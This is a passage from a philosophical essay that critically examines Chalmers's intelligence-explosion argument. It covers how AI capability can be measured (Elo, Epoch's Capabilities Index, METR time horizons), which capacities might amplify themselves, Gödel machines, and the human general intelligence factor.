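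The conclusion that some machine will be able to design the cure doesn't depend on the labels. If the seventh generation is the first that can do so, it is still the seventh after any relabelling that keeps the order.

The third premise now has to guarantee that the chain reaches the threshold, as δⁿ did before. With a fixed ratio above 1, G had to pass every level. With only an order, a chain could improve forever and stay below the machine that could design the cure. In the series that approaches 2, the seventh generation after humans is the first above 1.99, but no generation reaches 2. Krantz and colleagues include a requirement of this kind in their account of measurement, an Archimedean condition under which, roughly, equal steps must eventually cover any distance, however small the steps are. An order has no equal steps, so the defender has to argue directly that the chain gets as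 far as the threshold.

We can sometimes compare successive generations without a common scale. Take a list of 200 unsolved research problems, and suppose that each generation can solve every problem its creator could solve and at least one more on the list. Then the machines can solve all 200 within 200 generations, and nobody has to say how much better any of them is. But this supposition is very strong. A machine could be a better programmer than its creator and still solve none of the remaining problems, because they need experiments or data that programming doesn't supply. So the argument now depends mostly on the correlation premise instead of proportionality, and its defender still has to show that the chain of machines doesn't stall before the list is finished.

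The change also makes it impossible to keep trivial improvements out of the count. Chalmers does this by requiring every step to be at least δ, but an order does not show how large a step is. In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) gives an example in which the AI developer Anthropic already has a much stronger model and every other developer has given up. Releasing that model all at once would move the top of the ranking up one place, while releasing 100 small upgrades on the way to it would move the top up 100 places, which would look like a burst of progress. A defender can still say that the threshold lies a finite number of generations away, but "49 generations" has no particular meaning until someone specifies how much better a new generation has to be.

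### How the order can fail

Even the first premise is not safe if G combines several skills. Suppose that three successive machines take three tests, with these scores:

| Test | First machine | Second machine | Third machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Designing chips | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Proving theorems | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The second machine beats the first on two of the three tests, and the third beats the second on two, but the first beats the third on chips and theorems. If "better" means "wins on most tests", the third machine could build a copy of the first, and the copy would count as an improvement. The three could replace one another forever, each generation better than the last, without anything new appearing. Adding up the scores doesn't reveal this cycle, since every machine totals 6.

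Comparing each pair of generations on a different test can hide an overall decline. Suppose that engineers compare the first and second machines on chip design, where the score rises from 2 to 3, and the second and third on theorems, where it rises from 1 to 2. The third machine can still be worse than the first on both tests. This is a risk in AI because developers stop using a test once the best models score close to 100 per cent on it, and then evaluate the newest models on tests that the oldest ones never took.

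Cycles also occur in practice. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) studies them in relation to Elo ratings, which chess players and many AI researchers use to rank competitors. Elo gives each player one number and predicts the odds of a win from the difference between two players' numbers, which assumes that skill is transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance for every pairing, although paper always beats rock.

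Their more serious example has three programs that play the board game Go. One is a version of AlphaGo that relies on a network for judging positions, another is a version that relies on a network for proposing moves, and the third is a program called Zen. The table shows how often one beat another, and how often Elo predicted that it would:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
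| Judging version against proposing version | 70% | 41% |
| Proposing version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against judging version | 60% | 42% |

Each of the three programs beats one of the others and loses to the other, so there is no best program. Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win rates only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every group of three players. They also propose an extended rating that gives each player extra numbers to represent cycles. With two extra numbers, it picks the right favourite in all three pairings. But each player then has three numbers instead of one, and strict tracking is not defined for those.

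How common cycles are depends on the activity. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) says that real games usually have both transitive and cyclic parts, and that nobody can assign meaningful skill levels in a purely cyclic game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) mentions cycles in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, but its subtitle claims more generally that real-world games are "transitive, not additive". Such a game has a genuine ranking, but no set of ratings whose differences give the odds. The ranking would be enough for the version of the argument that uses only order, but not for strict tracking.

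Chalmers's definitions rule out cycles by assumption, because a parameter gives each system a single number and the order of numbers is transitive. If "more capable" does form cycles, no parameter measures that capability and the argument cannot start. A defender can avoid this by choosing a capacity narrow enough to involve a single test, or by requiring each generation to be at least as good as its creator at everything relevant and better at something. The second relation is always transitive but much harder to achieve. Cycles among machines outside the chain don't matter, since the argument needs only one chain of systems.

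Speed also makes it harder to order the generations. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers agrees with Hutter that an increase in speed is not easy to distinguish from an increase in intelligence. He suggests separating faster hardware from better algorithms as well as we can, and then stipulating which counts. That seems workable, but the stipulation can determine which system ranks higher. Lewis observes that an answer from the language model GPT-4 within a second is generally worth far more than an answer from its successor GPT-5 in a year.

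### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The most developed attempt at a common scale for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks behind it at 41. (A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a scoring rule.) Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they first applied to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

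score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is its slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in the shape of an S. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 per cent, and a steeper slope means that scores rise faster around that point. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once.

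Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose for simplicity that every slope is 1, and that a model scores 88 per cent on an easy benchmark and 27 per cent on a hard one. On the logistic curve, the model is then about 2 units above the easy benchmark and about 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is about 3 units harder. An old model that scored 50 per cent on the easy benchmark and a new one that scored 50 per cent on the hard benchmark are therefore about 3 units apart, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

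This deals with the problem of generations that take different tests if a single number describes each model. Otherwise, the links can mislead, as they would with the three machines that beat one another in a circle. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model's capabilities, but use one for simplicity. They also leave out any model with three or fewer benchmark results. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with Human* (2026), a later attempt to split the index into four, puts the best models above every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning but below human experts on fluid intelligence. On these results, whether AI+ exists depends on which ability is measured.

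The formula doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if one adds the same amount to every capability and every difficulty, or if one divides them all by some number and multiplies the slopes by that number. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark that tests common sense. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5 is therefore 15 per cent above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current index, but it was 35 or 46 per cent above on the 2025 scale, depending on the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages depend on where the zero is set, so they don't measure any property of the models, and strict tracking has no meaning on this index.

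The index is supposed to be an interval scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that this equality comes from assuming a logistic curve. Other curves fit benchmark data about as well and would give different distances between models. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

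Such a model would give genuine ratios if all the slopes were equal, because an extra unit of capability would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. But the slopes differ, even between benchmarks of the same difficulty. In Epoch's own example, WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so going from 140 to 150 on the index multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on the first and about 8 on the second. Lewis also points out that even if the ratios held on every benchmark, they would only describe success at answering benchmark questions. If one pupil gets 6 questions out of 10 right and another gets 4, the first has 1.5 times the marks and 2.25 times the odds, but neither figure measures how many times better the first pupil is at mathematics.

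Claims about acceleration also depend on the scale's intervals. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Lewis suspects the change comes partly from the benchmarks. Many of those released since then test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit recent models. On average, they also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He calls his evidence far from conclusive. The choice of benchmarks matters in any case, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, as Ho and colleagues note.

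I would not rely on the index to rank two models that score a point apart. It seems safest to treat it as a good ordinal scale and its intervals as a modelling assumption.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, uses a scale with a true zero. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

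Time is measured on a ratio scale, so a horizon of four hours is twice a horizon of two. A defender of Chalmers's argument could therefore take the horizon as G and ask whether doubling a model's horizon at least doubles the horizon of the models it can build. That question is definite, and it could not be posed using a ranking or the Capabilities Index.

But the choice of scale again decides whether the gains look proportionate. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's results and found a good fit (R² = 0.85) for the formula

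horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Every extra 0.19 units of capability therefore doubles the horizon. Suppose that each new model is 0.19 units more capable than its creator, starting from GPT-5 at 2.65. The horizon then doubles with every generation, while the percentage gain in C falls from 7 per cent in the first generation to about 4 per cent in the tenth. Strict tracking holds for the horizon but not for C, although both describe the same models. Lewis similarly calls charts of the two measures essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis.

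He also shows that treating the horizon as capability itself has an odd consequence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719, so this single update would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI. The successor's horizon is 2.5 times as long when measured by the length of task a model completes 50 per cent of the time, but only about 1.4 times as long at 80 per cent. So even with time as the unit, δ depends on how reliable we want the machine to be.

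Lewis proposes that horizons grow exponentially partly because the time a person needs may rise exponentially with a task's difficulty. A steady improvement in a model would then produce exponential growth in its horizon. The times also depend on whom METR measures. Its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to attempt the same tasks from METR's codebase. If experts were ten times faster at everything, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the ratios between horizons would stay the same, but an advantage that grows with the length of the task would change the ratios.

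The scale also has a limited range. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model well past that limit is clearly ahead of one with a two-hour horizon, but nobody can say by what factor, and two models past the limit may be impossible to rank. Longer tasks would extend the range, but would require finding people to do them.

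Dennett objects that any measure humans devise will be anthropocentric. His objection applies directly here, since the unit is an hour of human work. Lewis makes the same complaint about calling AI "jagged" for being superhuman at some things and poor at others. He imagines a scientist who is a bat and finds human vision astonishing and human biosonar atrocious. Chalmers thinks the argument may still hold on a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise, and adds that Dennett gives no reason to reject any premise.

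For H, it is probably enough that a human-centred measure captures something people care about, as Chalmers also replied. For G, that reply leaves a problem that gets worse as the machines improve. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. If he would never have managed it, the task has no length in human hours, and neither do many of the tasks that would distinguish one superhuman machine from the next. Researchers could instead let the machines compete with each other, which needs no human timings, but the Go programs show that such contests need not produce a ranking. A threshold in H is easier to keep, because doctors can test whether a cure works even if no human could have found it.

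## Which capacities could be self-amplifying

Chalmers's restated argument works for any capacity that meets his conditions, so the next step is to look for one. A candidate for G has to pass three tests:

- *Takeoff.* People can create systems with more of the capacity than people have.
- *Feedback.* More of the capacity makes a system better at creating systems with it. Strict tracking also requires this improvement to be at least proportionate.
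- *Comparison.* We can tell which of two generations has more of the capacity, and how many times more if the argument uses ratios.

Five capacities seem worth testing: programming (Chalmers's own example), AI research (including the choice of which experiments to run), hardware design, learning efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of experience), and processing speed. The table gives a rough assessment of each on takeoff and comparison.

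| Capacity | Takeoff | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Probably passes | Test scores, or the hours a person would need |
| AI research | Open | No agreed unit, since results also depend on luck and equipment |
| Hardware design | Open | Performance of the best chip designed on a fixed budget |
| Learning efficiency | Depends on whether we count examples or hours | Examples or hours needed to reach a given score |
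| Processing speed | Passed long ago | Operations per second |

Toby Walsh doubts that we can take takeoff for granted. In a Scroll.in article, he argues that the tipping point for self-improvement is unlikely to lie below human intelligence, because people could then probably simulate such a machine today and start the process. If it lies well above human intelligence, people might not be smart enough to build a machine that reaches it. The first claim is doubtful, since people are smarter than mice but have not been able to build one. The second is a fair warning about building whole minds. Yampolskiy mentions a similar worry in *The Singularity May Be Near*, that human programmers already have access to their own source code, DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. But the restated argument only needs people to build something that surpasses them in one capacity,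 as they did with Deep Blue, a computer that played chess far better than its engineers.

### Where the feedback could break

Feedback is the harder test for all five candidates, though it could break at a different place in each.

If people wrote AI systems line by line, a better programmer would write a better one. But a system that learns gets most of its ability from training. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that deep learning's advances in speech recognition and vision came largely from larger data sets and deeper networks. Suppose it takes a week to write the code for a new model and 13 weeks to train it. If a programmer could write the code instantly, the total would fall only from 14 weeks to 13. Better code might also speed up the training, but the main reason programming might not be self-amplifying is that code may not be what limits the next AI programmer.

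AI research aims directly at better AI systems, so some feedback is likely as long as those systems are better at research and not just at recognising faces. Here the doubtful part is proportion. Suppose that one idea in 100 works and that researchers pick ideas at random. Perfect judgement would cut the number of experiments per success from 100 to 1, and after that no improvement in choosing experiments could help. If the easy ideas run out and only one in 1,000 works, researchers have to choose ten times as well just to keep their old pace. Walsh cites a related idea from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who called it the "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. (How quickly ideas get harder to find is a question for the economics of research.)

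The products of hardware design are easy to measure. The number of computations per joule has doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s, a trend that Walsh cites as Koomey's law. But feedback occurs only if the software that designs chips runs on the new chips, and they make that software faster without making it better at design. Chalmers calls this loop a "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Faster design software also doesn't speed up the factories that have to manufacture each new chip.

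A system that learns twice as much from the same examples is not necessarily good at inventing learning algorithms. Walsh's evidence is that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general, and that average IQ has risen only slowly over the past century. An efficient learner might become a good AI researcher sooner than its creator did, but it would then be using its research ability to build better systems.

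Processing speed fails by itself for the simplest reason. Doubling the speed of a pocket calculator doesn't enable it to build a faster calculator.

So none of the five clearly amplifies itself alone. But Chalmers allows capacities to amplify each other, and AI research combined with speed is probably the strongest pair. Better research can find algorithms that need fewer steps, which let a machine run more experiments in a month. The doubt about proportion still applies to this pair, but it is harder to dismiss than programming alone.

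### Why speed is kept apart from intelligence

Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, and he treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent. Machines could keep doubling in speed while solving only problems that their creators could have solved with more time. They could also become more intelligent with each generation while each one took as long to build as the last. If speed counted as intelligence, faster chips alone could seem to prove the argument.

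Walsh makes the same separation when he argues, adapting an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decently, since its neural network is very similar to a human one, but he admits that this is speculation until someone can experiment on an accurately simulated dog. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a better answer, arguing that the possibility of brain emulation undermines Walsh's argument. If engineers can copy a human brain in software and run it faster, they get a fast-thinking person, who can play chess. Speed multiplies existing ability, so it may add a great deal to a system that can already design machines but adds nothing to one that can't.

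This makes the line hard to draw in practice. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter looks at what happens when different parts of a simulated world speed up:

- If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, nobody inside notices, and everyone makes the same decisions as before.
- If only one inhabitant speeds up, it has more time to think between one observation and the next. Its decisions should improve, though there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from so little information.
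- If only the surroundings speed up, the inhabitant gets more information for each decision but has less time to digest it.

Extra computing power can improve decisions or leave them unchanged. Hutter notes that many AI programs use "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. A chess program of this kind running on a processor twice as fast examines more positions in the time allowed and plays better moves. Chalmers counts only behaviour when he measures intelligence, and the program's behaviour has improved even though only the speed changed. Hutter also asks about two programs that give the same output for every input, one of which is faster because its method is more efficient. Finding the more efficient method took ingenuity, but it is not obvious that the faster program is more intelligent.

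In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers blurs the distinction between speed and intelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years (about 158 million seconds) on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He thinks that speed and numbers alone might produce such a being, and that it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Whether to call this intelligence hardly matters for the consequences, but it matters for testing the premises, because a speed explosion relies on better chips and factories, while an intelligence explosion relies on better designers.

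### Heylighen's objection about interaction with the world

Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher who contributed to the symposium, argues that intelligence depends on having a body that interacts with the world as well as on processing information. Chalmers replies that designers could give an AI a robotic body and have it live among other intelligent systems. Alternatively, people could simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings, though this would take more computing power than simulating the brain alone. Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values could act like a shortage of resources and make an explosion level off. Chalmers responds that Heylighen's only reason for this is that values need a rich environment, and that an AI can have one.

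This answers Heylighen if his claim is that machines can't be intelligent. It is less convincing as a defence of a rapid explosion, because faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes. Suppose that designing each generation takes nine months of thinking and one month of tests on physical equipment. A designer that thinks nine times as fast finishes in two months instead of ten, but no increase in thinking speed can bring the total below one month. Simulated tests could help if they are accurate and run faster than the real ones. The need to interact with the world therefore seems to limit how quickly a capacity can amplify itself, but we can infer little from it about how far the capacity can go.

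### Ability at a task and ability to improve at it

Chalmers writes that if people produce AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh disputes this sentence by distinguishing between doing a task well and getting better at it. First, he argues, progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy, and algorithms often reach a limit on a task that no adjustment seems to raise. Second, a system that uses machine learning to understand texts or prove identities need not be able to improve the algorithm it learns with. His example in 2016 was deep learning, which had become much better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself, since people had made every improvement to the algorithms.

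The second objection doesn't fit the sentence Walsh quotes. There, Chalmers gets from AI to AI+ by saying that *we* will improve the algorithm, so it doesn't matter whether the AI could do so itself. The objection fits the later step from AI+ to AI++ much better, because the machines have to do the designing in that step.

Yampolskiy replies to that step by arguing that a superintelligent system, by definition, surpasses humans in all domains. It would therefore be better at AI research too, and could improve its successor up to whatever limits exist. But he adds that nobody knows whether such improvement is possible, and he calls this objection "probably the strongest" of the six Walsh raises.

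Another weakness of the reply is that it depends on the definition that the restated argument gave up. If G is one specific capacity, such as programming, having more of it implies nothing about ability at AI research. Even a machine that surpasses humans at everything is guaranteed only to be a better AI researcher than humans, and we still don't know how much better its successor will be.

Walsh's examples also favour his case. Recognising speech and designing learning algorithms have almost nothing in common, so progress in one unsurprisingly did not spread to the other. The distinction narrows as the task gets closer to building AI systems, and it nearly disappears when the task is to build better AI researchers. (Developers' own records are needed to judge whether current systems are any good at this.) His objection is therefore strong against the claim that learning efficiency is self-amplifying,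 but weak against the same claim about AI research ability.

### Why teaching probably fails

The "superteacher" parody is a useful test case because it meets Walsh's demand that doing a task and improving how it is done be the same activity, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion.

Chalmers doubts that teaching even passes the takeoff test. We can train ordinary teachers, but no simple extension of that training obviously produces someone who surpasses every existing teacher. He also doubts the feedback, because inheritance is imperfect and the brain has limits. Both problems arise because a teacher works on a brain that somebody else made and can't enlarge its memory or speed it up. Each pupil also starts without the teacher's knowledge, so the main effect of a teacher who is 10 per cent better is that pupils reach the old level a little sooner.

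Chalmers says that a defender of Good can argue that AI design is different from teaching. It differs in at least two relevant ways. Designers can change the learner itself, by giving it a larger memory or a different structure. They can also copy a finished system, so a new generation can begin with everything the previous one knew. This removes the particular ceiling that stops teachers. It doesn't show that a designer who is 10 per cent better produces a designer who is 10 per cent better again, a claim that has no more support for AI design than for teaching.

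The difference also depends on how people build AI. If developers keep the same kind of network and only choose better training material, they are doing something close to teaching, and the network's capacity limits what they can achieve.

### Gödel machines as the limit case

Someone might hope to guarantee feedback by building it into the design. The AI researcher Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

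1. The program starts with two parts. One part deals with the task, and the other searches for proofs.
2. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its environment, and its utility function, which is a formula for what counts as success. The formula includes the cost of computing.
3. The searcher generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. It is looking for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
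4. When it finds such a proof, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too. Then whatever code is now in place takes over.

"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing the search and making any better rewrite that turns up later. So a proof in step 3 shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine can't get stuck with a change that looks good now but rules out a better one. The machine has no separate level for improving the improver, because the searcher is part of the code it may rewrite.

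The practical obstacle is finding the proofs. Schmidhuber gives easy cases, such as proving that a little work is justified if it doubles the speed of a subroutine the machine will use for as long as it runs. Most improvements in AI are harder to prove useful. Researchers who try a new network design usually can't prove in advance that it will translate better, so they train it and test it. A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful with its available time and memory, and Gödel's theorems imply that some true statements can't be proved from its axioms however long it searches.

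The initial search is also extremely slow. It tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets about one step in 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to reach that program's first step. Schmidhuber proves that the search is optimal in the sense that this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but a constant factor of 10³⁰ still makes the search impractical. The machine could speed up its searcher, but first it would have to find a proof that this is worthwhile.

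Schmidhuber contributed to the symposium and claimed that his machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that he was "given pause" by how far implementation lagged behind the theory. (Self-improving programs that people have built and run generally test their changes instead of proving that they help.)

Even if computers were infinitely fast, a Gödel machine wouldn't settle the question, because its theorem guarantees only that each rewrite raises expected utility, which may not make the machine better at improving itself. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. There, the machine may delete its proof searcher, because searching takes time away from that action. That rewrite is optimal and ends further self-improvement. The theorem also doesn't determine how large any improvement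 will be or how many will follow, so even a perfectly rational self-improver need not have a self-amplifying capacity.

### What the capacity belongs to

So far, "a system with more G" could mean a trained model alone, or the model together with the computers it runs on, the data it can use and the people and other models it works with. Chalmers defines G for cognitive systems and doesn't limit how large a system can be. He allows for an "extended mind", in which a brain in sophisticated surroundings has capacities far beyond those of the brain alone. His induction begins with "us", which could mean one person or all AI researchers and their equipment.

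The choice of what counts as AI₀ can make the takeoff test look easier than it is. No individual builds a frontier AI model. If AI₀ is the whole field, AI₁ has to surpass the whole field at building AI systems, and outperforming every individual researcher is not enough. If AI₀ is one researcher, the test is easier, but that researcher did not create AI₁. The test has to compare systems of the same kind, such as a laboratory before and after it starts using the new model.

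A laboratory can also improve by buying things, but Yampolskiy excludes this from recursive self-improvement. A system that gets more of the same kind of memory performs better without becoming better at improving itself. To count, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Hutter similarly distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into increasingly efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter is turned into computers of the same efficiency. The inward explosion ends at the best possible computer, and the outward one ends when no more matter is within reach. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion with fixed computing power is implausible even if the algorithms improve.

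More colleagues are a resource too. Hutter considers a simulated society that uses all its extra computing power to add members. No member becomes more intelligent, but the society may produce more inventions a year, and someone who treats it as a single organism might see an intelligence explosion. Hutter notes that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but he doesn't think it's obvious that the effect continues however large the group gets. He also sees no clear correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent it is.

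An explosion in the G of a whole laboratory could still be real and important. Better models could earn money for more chips, which could in turn produce better models. But such an explosion depends on investment and supply as much as on design ability, and it can fail because customers stop paying or chip factories can't keep up. Suppose a model running on 1,000 chips designs a successor as good as itself, while on 10,000 chips it designs one twice as good. The laboratory's G has grown, but the extra chips account for all the gain. To find out whether design ability is amplifying itself, researchers would have to give the old and new models the same chips, data, time and colleagues, then compare the successors they design.

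## Evidence from human intelligence testing

The restated argument also needs H, the capacity people care about, to rise with G. Most evidence on whether one mental ability rises with another comes from testing people. Those who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on almost every other, even when the tests are as different as defining words and solving visual puzzles. Psychologists summarise this pattern with one number per person, called the general factor, or g. Chalmers thinks a measure of intelligence might correlate closely with some human capacities, perhaps calculation, and less closely with others, perhaps wisdom. He also calls it far from trivial that the same correlations would hold in artificial systems.

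### From a table of correlations to one factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 if they have no such tendency. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the general factor in 1904, in "'General Intelligence,' Objectively Determined and Measured". He tested 123 people in all, but his main results come from 33 boys at an English preparatory school. He compared their examination places in several subjects with their musical ability and with how well they could tell which of two notes was higher. These are four of his six measures (the figures for pitch and music come from the 22 boys who took music lessons):

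| | Classics | English | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Suppose that every result is the sum of a general factor and something specific to that subject, and that the specific parts are unrelated. Each subject then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. If c, e and m are the loadings of classics, English and music, then

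c × e = 0.78, c × m = 0.63, e × m = 0.51

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c² = 0.96, so c is 0.98, e is 0.79 and m is 0.64. This doesn't show that a single factor explains the correlations, because three unknowns can usually fit three numbers. Pitch can be used to test that, since its correlation with classics implies a loading of 0.67. That loading predicts correlations of 0.53 with English and 0.43 with music. The actual figures are 0.54 and 0.40, so one factor reproduces the table quite well.

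The square of a loading is the share of the variance (a measure of how much people differ) in that subject that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 96, 63, 45 and 41 per cent, an average of 61. Applying principal components, a common modern method, to all six measures gives about 68 per cent, though a sample of a few dozen schoolboys is too small for a precise estimate.

There were signs in Spearman's own data that one factor is not enough. After he corrected for measurement error, the factor shared by two Latin exercises correlated at only 0.86 with the factor shared by two French exercises, so about 26 per cent of the variance in each was specific to that language. Larger sets of tests later revealed many such clusters of related tests. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged the results in three layers,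 with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones above and a general factor at the top. This factor's share of the variance differs from one set of tests to another. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi puts it between a quarter and two-thirds, and typically at about a third.

The pattern also appears outside Western schools. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for it in existing data from countries that were neither Western nor industrialised. Warne's article *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), on the website of RIOT IQ, a company that sells tests, reports that the data covered 97 samples and 50,103 people. The analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors, and analysing those factors produced a single one. According to The Psychologist,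 the first factor accounted for almost half the variance on average. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* later reported that 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests and all 55 correlations were positive.

Warne and Burningham (2019) caution that finding the factor in two societies doesn't allow researchers to compare their levels of ability, because they would first have to establish that the tests work the same way in both. This problem is worse when comparing a person with a machine. A person who can recite a long poem probably has a good memory, but a program that can do so may just contain a copy of the poem.

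### Four explanations of the same correlations

Part of this result follows from algebra. Shalizi points out that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis must find a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. *Factor Models in Statistics* derives this from a theorem about matrices of positive numbers. The positive correlations therefore already imply a general factor. That factor can also account for a large share of the variance without any special cause. When Shalizi filled tables for five imaginary tests with random positive correlations, the leading factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average, about as much as Warne and Burningham found in people. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer adds in Cato Unbound (2007) that a set of tests with only positive correlations can still need any number of dimensions to describe it.

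Arthur Jensen (1986), in *g: Artifact or Reality?*, defends the general factor by noting that large and varied sets of tests yield highly correlated general factors even when the sets are quite different. Shalizi replies that psychologists validate new intelligence tests partly by checking that they correlate with the old ones. In his first random example, dropping the test that fitted worst raised the factor's share of the variance from 56 to 68 per cent. This reply weakens Jensen's evidence but does not make the factor useless. In *g, a statistical myth*, a LessWrong discussion of Shalizi's essay, a critic called Dalliard argues that people can differ along a single scale whatever produces the differences in the brain. That seems right, and it is enough for ranking people. But an inference from people to machines depends on what causes the differences, because machines may not share that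 cause.

The simplest explanation is that one property of the brain affects every kind of thinking. If so, improving the same property, or an equivalent one, in a machine would raise its abilities together. Nobody has identified such a property, so this explanation doesn't lead to a definite prediction about machines.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed during the 1910s that the correlations need no common cause at all. Suppose the mind contains a very large number N of independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random selection of them. If one test uses a fraction p of the bonds and another uses a fraction q, they share about Npq bonds. Dividing that overlap by the square root of Np × Nq gives a correlation of

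√p × √q

The correlation between two tests is a product of two loadings, exactly as it would be if a general factor existed. Two tests that each use half the bonds will correlate at about 0.5. Shalizi simulated a version with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 people. Only three abilities were used in every test, yet one factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and for an average of 29 per cent over a thousand repetitions. He doesn't offer this as a serious account of thought, and real intelligence tests fit a single factor less well than his simulated ones did.

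Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson denied describing how the mind physically works, and that his model comes down to Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, had already revived the model as a serious rival to Spearman's. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) shows how to fit the bonds model to test scores. It calls the two models statistically indistinguishable but says they imply radically different accounts of the brain. On Thomson's account, two abilities of a machine will rise together to the extent that they use the same components and those components improve. A machine with separate programs for chess and translation should show no correlation between the two abilities.

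Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out independent but help each other to develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Their equations come from ecology. For two abilities, the levels at which growth stops are

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

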